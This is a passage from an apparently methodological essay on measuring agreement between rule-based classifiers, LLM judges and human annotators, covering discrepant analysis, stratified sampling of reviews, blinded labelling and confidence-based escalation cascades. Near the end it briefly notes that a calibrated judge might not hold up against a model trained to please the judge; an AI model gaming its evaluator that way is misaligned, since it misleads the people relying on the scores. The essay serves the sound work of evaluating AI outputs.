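|---|---|
| Same label | 80 |
| Both labels right, but one more specific | 17 |
| Ambiguous program | 8 |
| One label clearly better | 5 |

The labels differed on 30 programs, or 27%, so the bound would imply that either the rule or the judge was wrong on at least 15 of them. But on 17 of these programs, the rule and the judge had in effect answered questions at different levels of detail. For example, one label might be "dynamic programming" and the other "bottom-up tabulation", which is one way of doing dynamic programming. Without those 17, the labels differ on 13 programs, and the bound falls to 6.5. If the ambiguous programs also have no single right label, only five disagreements remain as evidence of error.

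Narula and colleagues count these five as a "genuine error rate" of about 5%, but the true rate could be higher, because the rule and the judge may have made the same mistake on some of the 80 programs where they agreed. In a separate check of 100 programs, 87% of the rule's labels were confirmed, and the researchers sensibly use the other 13% as a cautious estimate of the rule's error rate.

Young's results have the same problem on a larger scale. The cascade and Sonnet 4 disagreed on 44% of the traces with a professor hint, but the 22% bound applies only if both were labelling the same thing.

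### Five sources of disagreement

A disagreement can come from at least five sources, and each has a test that can reveal it.

| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | Run each classifier again on the same cases | A classifier often disagrees with itself |
| A systematic fault in one classifier | Count the disagreements in each direction | Most of them run one way |
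| Different constructs under one name | Rewrite the definition and apply both classifiers again | Disagreement falls |
| Different information | Give both classifiers the same input | Disagreement falls |
| More than one defensible label | Ask several people | Careful people also disagree |

**Chance variation.** *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores could vary so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary in the worst case. A written rule always gives the same label for the same input, so if a judge changes 4% of its verdicts when it runs again, chance can explain only a small part of a 27% disagreement between the two.

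A disagreement between classifiers can show a systematic fault. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave language models three facts about a user and asked for personal texts such as a dating profile. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled each claim about the user as grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or fabricated. A person who couldn't see those labels labelled 400 of the claims and disagreed with Claude on 41.

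For 22 claims, either the person or the judge chose "fabricated" and the other chose a milder label. The person was the harsher of the two on 18 of them. McNemar's statistic for this split is (18 − 4)² / 22, or 8.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In one case, the user had mentioned knitting, a parrot and playing the piano, and the model claimed that the user sat in coffee houses. The person called this fabricated and the judge called it a stereotype.

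At the other end of the scale, the person labelled ten claims as grounded that the judge did not, and the reverse happened once. The judge therefore used both extreme labels less often than the person did. A simple count of milder and harsher verdicts, 24 against 17, would not have shown this. The sample contained 100 claims for each of the judge's labels, although the labels are not equally common in the benchmark. After weighting for that, the disagreements over fabricated claims are still uneven, at about 3.9% of all claims in one direction and 1.2% in the other.

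Disagreements that all go in one direction don't establish which classifier is wrong. The person may have been too strict about what counts as fabricated, and it would take a third reader to decide.

**Different constructs.** Telling both classifiers to name the most specific algorithm would probably have settled most of the 17 disagreements over detail in Narula and colleagues' comparison. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the instructions for the political science task of deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The new instructions had clearer definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha.

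The coders were the paper's authors. They had already labelled the same texts once and then written the new instructions, so other coders might see a smaller gain. But most of the recent language models also agreed more with the coders under the new instructions, and familiarity with the texts can't explain that. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse, perhaps because the instructions were more complex.

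Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better definition. Telling classifiers to label every unclear text "no" would make them agree more often, but the labels might no longer measure what the researchers care about.

Two classifiers can disagree because they were given different information. Young's panel, for example, was given less of the longer traces than Sonnet 4 was. Even one extra item can affect a judge's scores. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges of a system that decides whether records in two databases describe the same thing. Reversing the system's decision in the prompt moved the judges' scores by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs. Two equally able judges could therefore disagree because only one was shown the decision. Giving both judges the same input is not always simple, since hiding the decision changes the task from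 judging a match to predicting one.

Sun and colleagues say that their judge and human annotator worked from the same information, but the judge's prompt also included the model's full reply and the user's true profile. The profile was for a separate accuracy check, and the prompt told the judge to base its main label on the three facts. Even so, access to the profile may have made the judge less likely to label an unsupported claim fabricated when the claim happened to be true. Running the judge again without the profile would show whether this explains some of its leniency.

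Classifiers can disagree because an item has more than one defensible label. *WER is Unaware* (2025) had a judge and two clinicians rate how much errors in transcripts of conversations with patients changed the clinical meaning. The judge's kappa was 0.713 with the first clinician and 0.497 with the second, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.505. A team that compared the judge with only the second clinician might have blamed the judge for disagreements that another clinician would also have had.

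A split between people does not prove that both labels are defensible, though. One clinician matched the study's reference labels 94% of the time and the other 80%, so some of their disagreement probably came from mistakes. Asking more people doesn't necessarily settle the matter. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which the split usually stayed about the same however many people labelled an item. It helps to ask the same people again later, because they are unlikely to repeat a slip of attention but should repeat a settled opinion.

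### Texts that divide people and models

In their main study, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether models disagree about the same texts that people disagree about. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three human coders and 13 language models applied the same written instructions. The coders did not discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information that the models lacked.

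When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow more than one reading. Comparing the model with a single human label can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers therefore looked at how the models' votes split on each text. With $p$ for the share of models that answered "yes", they measured disagreement as

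$$2p(1-p),$$

which is the probability that two randomly drawn votes differ, if the same model can be drawn twice. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

| Tasks | Model disagreement when the coders were unanimous | Model disagreement when the coders were split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

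The models disagreed with each other roughly three times as much on texts the coders also disagreed on. An 11–2 vote would produce a value of roughly 0.25. A group of 165 online workers showed a similar pattern, although they agreed with the coders less often than the models did.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to ambiguity in the texts and instructions. That is plausible, especially given the improvement from the rewritten instructions, but they tested the rewrite on only one task. A difficult text with a single right answer could also divide both people and models. The overlap shows that both have trouble with the same texts, but establishing that those texts have no single true label would take more evidence.

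The study also found that recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. On the tasks with higher agreement, the coders' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other tasks, the coders averaged only 0.28. For one of these, identifying emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance, so matching them would be very weak evidence of a model's ability.

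### Variation as error and as information

Researchers disagree about what to do when people label the same item differently. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes two approaches. The more common one treats the differences as noise and removes them, by majority vote or by discarding items with low agreement. The other keeps every person's label and uses the spread to train or test models.

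Plank argues for keeping the labels. She distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from "human label variation", in which several labels are plausible. She accepts that a single true label makes sense when people largely agree on the answer, as they do about the capital of Italy, but says it often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the difference in a statistical model. In the version with one shared truth, an item has a true label $\mu_j$, and people depart from it because the item is difficult, because of their own lasting tendencies or because of passing lapses. In the other version, person $i$ has a personal truth for item $j$,

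$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's stable difference in interpretation. People can still make mistakes in this version, but only by departing from their own considered view.

The paper's invented examples test both approaches well. In one, two annotators each label the same factual claim twice, that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The annotator with medical knowledge labels it true both times, and the other labels it false both times. The disagreement is stable, but the second annotator is wrong, and keeping both labels as equally valid would preserve the mistake. Treating the difference as error is right here, although a majority vote would not correct the mistake if most of the annotators lacked medical knowledge.

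Annotators can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without misreading it. Asked twice, one says yes both times and another says no both times. If 40 people in 100 find the sentence offensive, keeping that split is more informative than a majority label of "not offensive", which discards their view. But contested labels can also contain errors. Another annotator considers sarcasm offensive but regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss", so those labels are wrong even by the annotator's own standard.

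In both main examples, two people give opposite answers and stick to them, so repeated labelling alone can't show whether a disagreement is factual or a matter of interpretation. Someone has to decide what the question is about and what would count as evidence for an answer.

The definition of an error can change where errors seem to come from. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of statements that four people had labelled for whether one statement followed from the other. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels and the reasons given for them. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, the errors varied much more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between people (0.09). When they instead counted the labels that people later rejected as their own mistakes, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between people. Four people are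 too few to measure differences between annotators precisely, but the reversal is large.

The choice also affects how good a classifier appears to be. In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed disagreement deconvolution, which accounts for differences between annotators when measuring a classifier's performance. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, the method was meant to bring the measures closer to users' experience, and it gave lower scores than standard measures had.

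*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to model judges. Rating indeterminacy means that a person or model could consider more than one rating of the same item reasonable. Most rating tasks still force a single choice, and people and models may choose differently even when they consider the same ratings reasonable.

Suppose that 30 of 100 comments could reasonably be labelled either toxic or not toxic, and that people always label them "not toxic". Judge A labels those 30 "toxic" and labels the other 70 correctly. Judge B matches the human labels on the 30 but mislabels 10 of the clear comments. A standard comparison would favour Judge B, because it matches 90% of the human labels and Judge A matches 70%, even though only Judge B gave any unreasonable labels.

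Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick one of two answers, their choices can't reveal how many of them saw both as reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. One remedy is to let raters select every label they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In tests with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, the standard forced-choice approach sometimes chose a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller ratings.

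A team that needs only an overall rate can leave the ambiguous cases unresolved. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the rate twice, counting every ambiguous text as "no" the first time and "yes" the second. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive and 100 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 30% and 40%. The range is reliable only if the labels on the clear texts are right and the team has found all the ambiguous ones, so the researchers advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

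For some contested labels, a team can also ask a question that has one true answer. Whether a comment is offensive may depend on the reader, but a survey could estimate the share of adults in a particular country who would find it offensive. If one classifier puts that share at 20% and another at 60%, at least one of them is wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

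## Reviewing the cases on which classifiers disagree

Suppose that a rule and a judge each decide whether 1,000 replies are refusals. Both answer yes on 600 replies, both answer no on 250, and they disagree on the other 150. A team with little time might read only the 150 disagreements. Those are a good place to look for faults in either classifier, but they can't show how many errors the two have in common. A fuller review has six steps:

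1. Write down the definition of the label, including how to treat borderline cases.
2. Run both classifiers on the same cases with the same input, and count the cases in each cell of the two-by-two table.
3. Have people label a random sample from every cell without seeing the classifiers' labels.
4. Weight the results by the size of each cell to estimate the true rate and each classifier's errors.
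5. Sort the disagreements by source.
6. Repair a classifier, split the construct or report a range, and test any repair on new cases.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

Of the 150 disagreements, the reviewers find that 90 are refusals. Adding these to the 600 joint yeses gives a refusal rate of 69%, but this assumes that the classifiers are right whenever they agree. The reviewers then sample the agreements and find that 10% of the joint yeses and 4% of the joint noes are wrong. The estimated rate is now

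$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.04 + 0.15 \times 0.60 = 0.64.$$

The first figure was 5 points too high because it included 60 replies that both classifiers wrongly labelled as refusals and left out 10 refusals that neither recognised.

The judge's estimated error rates can be even further off. Suppose that the judge alone answered yes on 100 of the 150 disagreements and was right on 70 of those 100, while the rule alone answered yes on the other 50 and was right on 20. The estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity then depend on how much the team reviews.

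| Estimate for the judge | Rule's labels taken as correct | Only disagreements reviewed | Every cell sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Specificity | 71.4% | 90.3% | 75.0% |

Reviewing only the disagreements makes the judge's specificity look 15 points higher than it is. The judge wrongly flagged 90 of the 360 replies that were not refusals, but the rule made the same mistake on 60 of them, so nobody reviewed those 60.

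Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis. In the 1990s they often evaluated new DNA tests for infections this way, comparing the new test with an older method, such as growing the organism in a culture, and using a third test to settle disagreements. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this usually made a test look better than it was.

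Defenders of the practice argued that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than estimates that took the culture result as correct. Hadgu (1999) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*, whose subtitle calls the method "biased" and "unscientific". Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that either set of estimates can be closer to the truth. Settling the disagreements always raises the estimates, while errors in the older method usually lower them. In the refusal example, reviewing the disagreements brings the estimate of the judge's sensitivity closer to its true value but moves the estimate of its specificity much further away.

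The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is the best available. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a more recent systematic review, also notes that researchers typically don't recommend the method. Investigating disagreements is still common, and *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) shows an acceptable way to do it. The researchers retested samples on which the methods disagreed and published the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the new test's performance.

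Reviewing only the disagreements is enough to compare the overall accuracy of two classifiers. When the classifiers agree on a yes-or-no label, they are both right or both wrong, so the agreements can't favour either one. In the example, the judge is right on 100 of the disagreements and the rule on 50, so the judge is 5 percentage points more accurate, however many errors the two share. According to the FDA guidance, such a review can't quantify how much more often one test is right. That holds for sensitivity and specificity, which depend on the unknown number of true positives, but not for the difference in overall accuracy.

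Whoever settles the disagreements must be more reliable than the two classifiers. According to the guidance, a third test that is not a reference standard provides little or no usable information, and repeating one of the original tests provides none. Running the judge again would therefore be a poor way to settle a disagreement. A second language model might be little better, since it may share the first one's mistakes.

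### Dividing the reviews among the cells

A team that can afford 300 reviews has to decide how many to spend on each cell. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a standard answer in 1934. If cell $h$ contains $N_h$ cases, of which a share $p_h$ are truly positive, then the most precise estimate of the overall rate comes from dividing $n$ reviews as follows:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}.$$

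The square root measures how much the true labels vary within a cell. It is largest when half of the cases are positive and zero when all the cases have the same label, when a single review would be enough.

| Cell | Cases | Truly positive | Size × variability | Reviews | Share of cell reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 600 | 90% | 180 | 178 | 30% |
| Both no | 250 | 4% | 49 | 49 | 20% |
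| Disagree | 150 | 60% | 73 | 73 | 49% |

The formula samples disagreements at a higher rate than agreements but still assigns three quarters of the reviews to agreements. The team won't know the true shares in advance, so it can start with about 20 reviews per cell and use the results to decide how to divide the rest.

It doesn't matter much if the division is slightly wrong. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for the refusal rate among these 1,000 replies.

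| How the team divides 300 reviews | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size and variability | 178 | 49 | 73 | ±2.8 points |
| By size alone | 180 | 75 | 45 | ±3.0 points |
| All disagreements, then some agreements | 118 | 32 | 150 | ±3.3 points |
| At random, ignoring the cells | about 180 | about 75 | about 45 | ±4.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from using the cells at all. A team can read every disagreement to find faults and lose only half a point of precision, provided it keeps half of its reviews for cases on which the classifiers agree.

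The team also has to weight each cell by its size when it calculates the rate. With the first division, about 206 of the 300 reviewed replies would be refusals. That gives an unweighted rate of 69%, the same wrong answer as before, because the sample contains too few replies that both classifiers labelled as non-refusals. Weighting the cells gives 64%.

Hawkins and colleagues use an invented example to show how much sampling every cell can reduce the number of expensive tests. A new test and an older one label the same 3,000 specimens, and the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 90%. Applying a perfect but expensive test to 200 specimens from each of the four cells raises the estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. This takes 800 expensive tests, whereas a plain random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision. Sampling by cell needs fewer because every case the new test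 missed is among the 600 specimens it labelled negative, and 400 of the 800 expensive tests go to those.

Rare labels need more care because a small sample can easily miss them. Suppose that both classifiers label 9,000 replies harmless and that 45 of these are harmful. A random sample of 49 would contain none of the 45 about 78% of the time. If the team found none, it could rule out only a rate above about 6%, so more than 500 of the 9,000 replies could still be harmful. If missing such replies would be serious, the team needs to review far more of the replies that both classifiers label harmless than the formula suggests.

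A team that only wants to know how well a judge's scores agree with people's can use *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then label the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for all the outputs. Across 15 datasets, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection and needed 32.5% fewer human labels. It assumes that a subset with typical agreement between the judge and the other models also has typical agreement between the judge and people. It estimates only overall agreement, so it can't replace a sample from each cell when the team needs to know which errors the classifiers make.

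### Hiding the classifier's label from the reviewer

Reviewers who can see a classifier's label may simply accept it. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked language models for replies in a fixed format, with limits such as 250 characters for one field. A rule then sorted the failed replies by cause, such as text that was too long, an identifier with forbidden characters, or a "fence" of formatting marks around the reply.

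Verma checked the rule twice by labelling failures by hand. In the first check, Verma could see the rule's label and agreed with it on 140 of 144 failures. In the second, Verma labelled 100 new failures without seeing the rule's label and agreed with it on only 69. The second check covered only three categories, so the fairest comparison uses just those.

| Rule's label | Agreement with label shown | Agreement with label hidden |
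|---|---|---|
| Formatting fence | 25 of 25 | 34 of 40 |
| Invalid identifier | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Text too long | 30 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All three | 82 of 85 | 69 of 100 |

The rule probably didn't cause the drop. It gets its length errors from a program that counts characters, and when Verma rechecked the 31 disagreements, he found none in which the rule's label contradicted its definitions. In 18 of them, Verma had been unable to confirm by eye that the text was too long. The perfect agreement on length in the first check is therefore poor evidence for the rule, because the reviewer was confirming labels that can't be verified by reading alone.

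Hiding the label may not explain the whole difference. Verma had used the first set of failures to improve the rule and had consulted a language model while labelling them. Verma also wrote the rule and did all the labelling, so the results don't show how often another reviewer would have agreed with the labels.

Verma's experience suggests that reviewers also need the means to check a label. A character counter would have settled the 18 length cases. The screen also cut the middle out of long replies, so the reviewer sometimes saw less of the text than the rule was applied to. A reviewer who lacks the tools or text to check a label can make a sound classifier look bad. Showing the reviewer the classifier's label can have the opposite effect and hide a bad classifier's errors.

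### From disagreements to changes

How the team should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If the judge often gives different verdicts on the same text, the team can run it several times and take the majority verdict. If the classifiers received different text, the team can give both the same input.

If the reviewers mostly side with one classifier, the other probably needs a repair, such as a new pattern in the rule or a clearer instruction in the judge's prompt. The team then has to test the repair on new cases, since it will almost always look good on the mistakes it was made to fix. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise when they should not act, describes a similar process. Two of the researchers read the judge's labels in three main rounds, sampling 100 pairs of tasks each time, and revised the judge's rubric several times.

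Three annotators then independently labelled 200 of the agents' responses, and the researchers compared the judge's labels with the majority label. They differed on four responses, and each time the judge recorded that the agent had held back when most of the annotators thought it had not. Four disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a bias. In a later round, three people from outside the team labelled 80 responses on new tasks, and the judge differed from their majority once in each direction. The annotators labelled every response in the sample, including those on which they and the judge agreed, so these figures avoid the main fault of discrepant analysis.

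Some disagreements arise because a reply can have two faults when the label records only one. Verma's rule gave each failed reply a single cause, and a formatting fence took priority over any fault inside it. In four of the disagreements, the reviewer labelled the fault inside the fence instead. Neither answer was unreasonable, because many replies had both faults. When Verma removed the fences from 681 failed replies, 354 still broke another requirement, usually a length limit. Counting these hidden faults raised the number of length violations from 263 to 590. Labelling the fence and the other fault separately would remove this source of disagreement and show a developer when deleting the fence won't be enough.

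If careful reviewers still disagree after the team has clarified the definition, repairing a classifier won't help. The team should count the contested cases both ways and report the resulting range. The FDA suggests this as one option for tests with unclear results.

### Escalating uncertain cases

Reviewing a sample improves the estimated rate but leaves most individual labels unchecked. When individual labels matter, a team can accept only a judge's confident verdicts and pass the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. The difficulty is choosing how confident the judge has to be.

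Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The user sets a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance that the method fails, $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold $\lambda$ will satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

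The method finds the threshold from a calibration set, a few hundred cases that people have already labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops at the last threshold before the limit exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose the user tolerates 15% disagreement and a 10% chance of failure, and 300 calibration cases lie above a threshold. The threshold would pass with 36 disagreements (12%) but fail with 40 (13.3%), because with 40 the true rate could too easily be above 15%.

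Judges tend to overstate their confidence, so the researchers measure it indirectly. They have the judge imitate five different annotators, prompting it each time with a few examples of human preferences. If the imitated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot replies, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The guarantee would still hold with a worse measure of confidence, but the judge would have to leave more cases undecided.

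The full system is a cascade that starts with the small model Mistral 7B, passes uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and gives no verdict on those that remain uncertain. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of two datasets, using different random calibration sets.

| Method | Chatbot replies, target 85%: runs that met it | Share of pairs judged | Summaries, target 90%: runs that met it | Share of pairs judged |
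|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, threshold without a confidence limit | 54.4% | 60.9% | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 91.0% | 63.2% | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The cascade met its targets slightly more than 90% of the time, as guaranteed. When the threshold was chosen from the raw disagreement rate, without allowing for chance, the cascade met them only about half the time. These models are old, but the method doesn't depend on which judges it uses.

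The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested the cascade without meeting this assumption, calibrating it on replies from one group of chatbots and using it to judge replies from another. It still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But both groups came from the same website and answered the same kind of request, so the test doesn't show that a threshold would carry over to a new subject or to a model trained to please the judge.

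The guarantee also covers only average agreement with people across all the accepted cases. The people may still be wrong, and the judge may do worse on some kinds of case than on others. On the chatbot replies, the cascade would accept about 632 of 1,000 pairs, and about 90 of those verdicts would still contradict the human label. If the judge and a second classifier confidently make the same mistake, neither low confidence nor disagreement will send the case to a reviewer. A team that escalates uncertain cases therefore still needs to check a random sample of the accepted ones.

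Jung and colleagues leave the remaining 368 pairs without a verdict, whereas *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system for factual questions that passes such cases to people. The judge first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if it isn't confident, and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure. The search could correct some errors that a second language model would share, because it gives the judge evidence from outside its training.

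Human reviewers will find escalated cases harder than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each pair of chatbot answers. On average, 90% of the votes went to the more popular answer on pairs that the cascade had judged, compared with 82% on pairs it had left undecided. One reviewer's verdict is therefore less dependable on escalated cases, so it makes sense to ask several reviewers about each one and record how their verdicts split.
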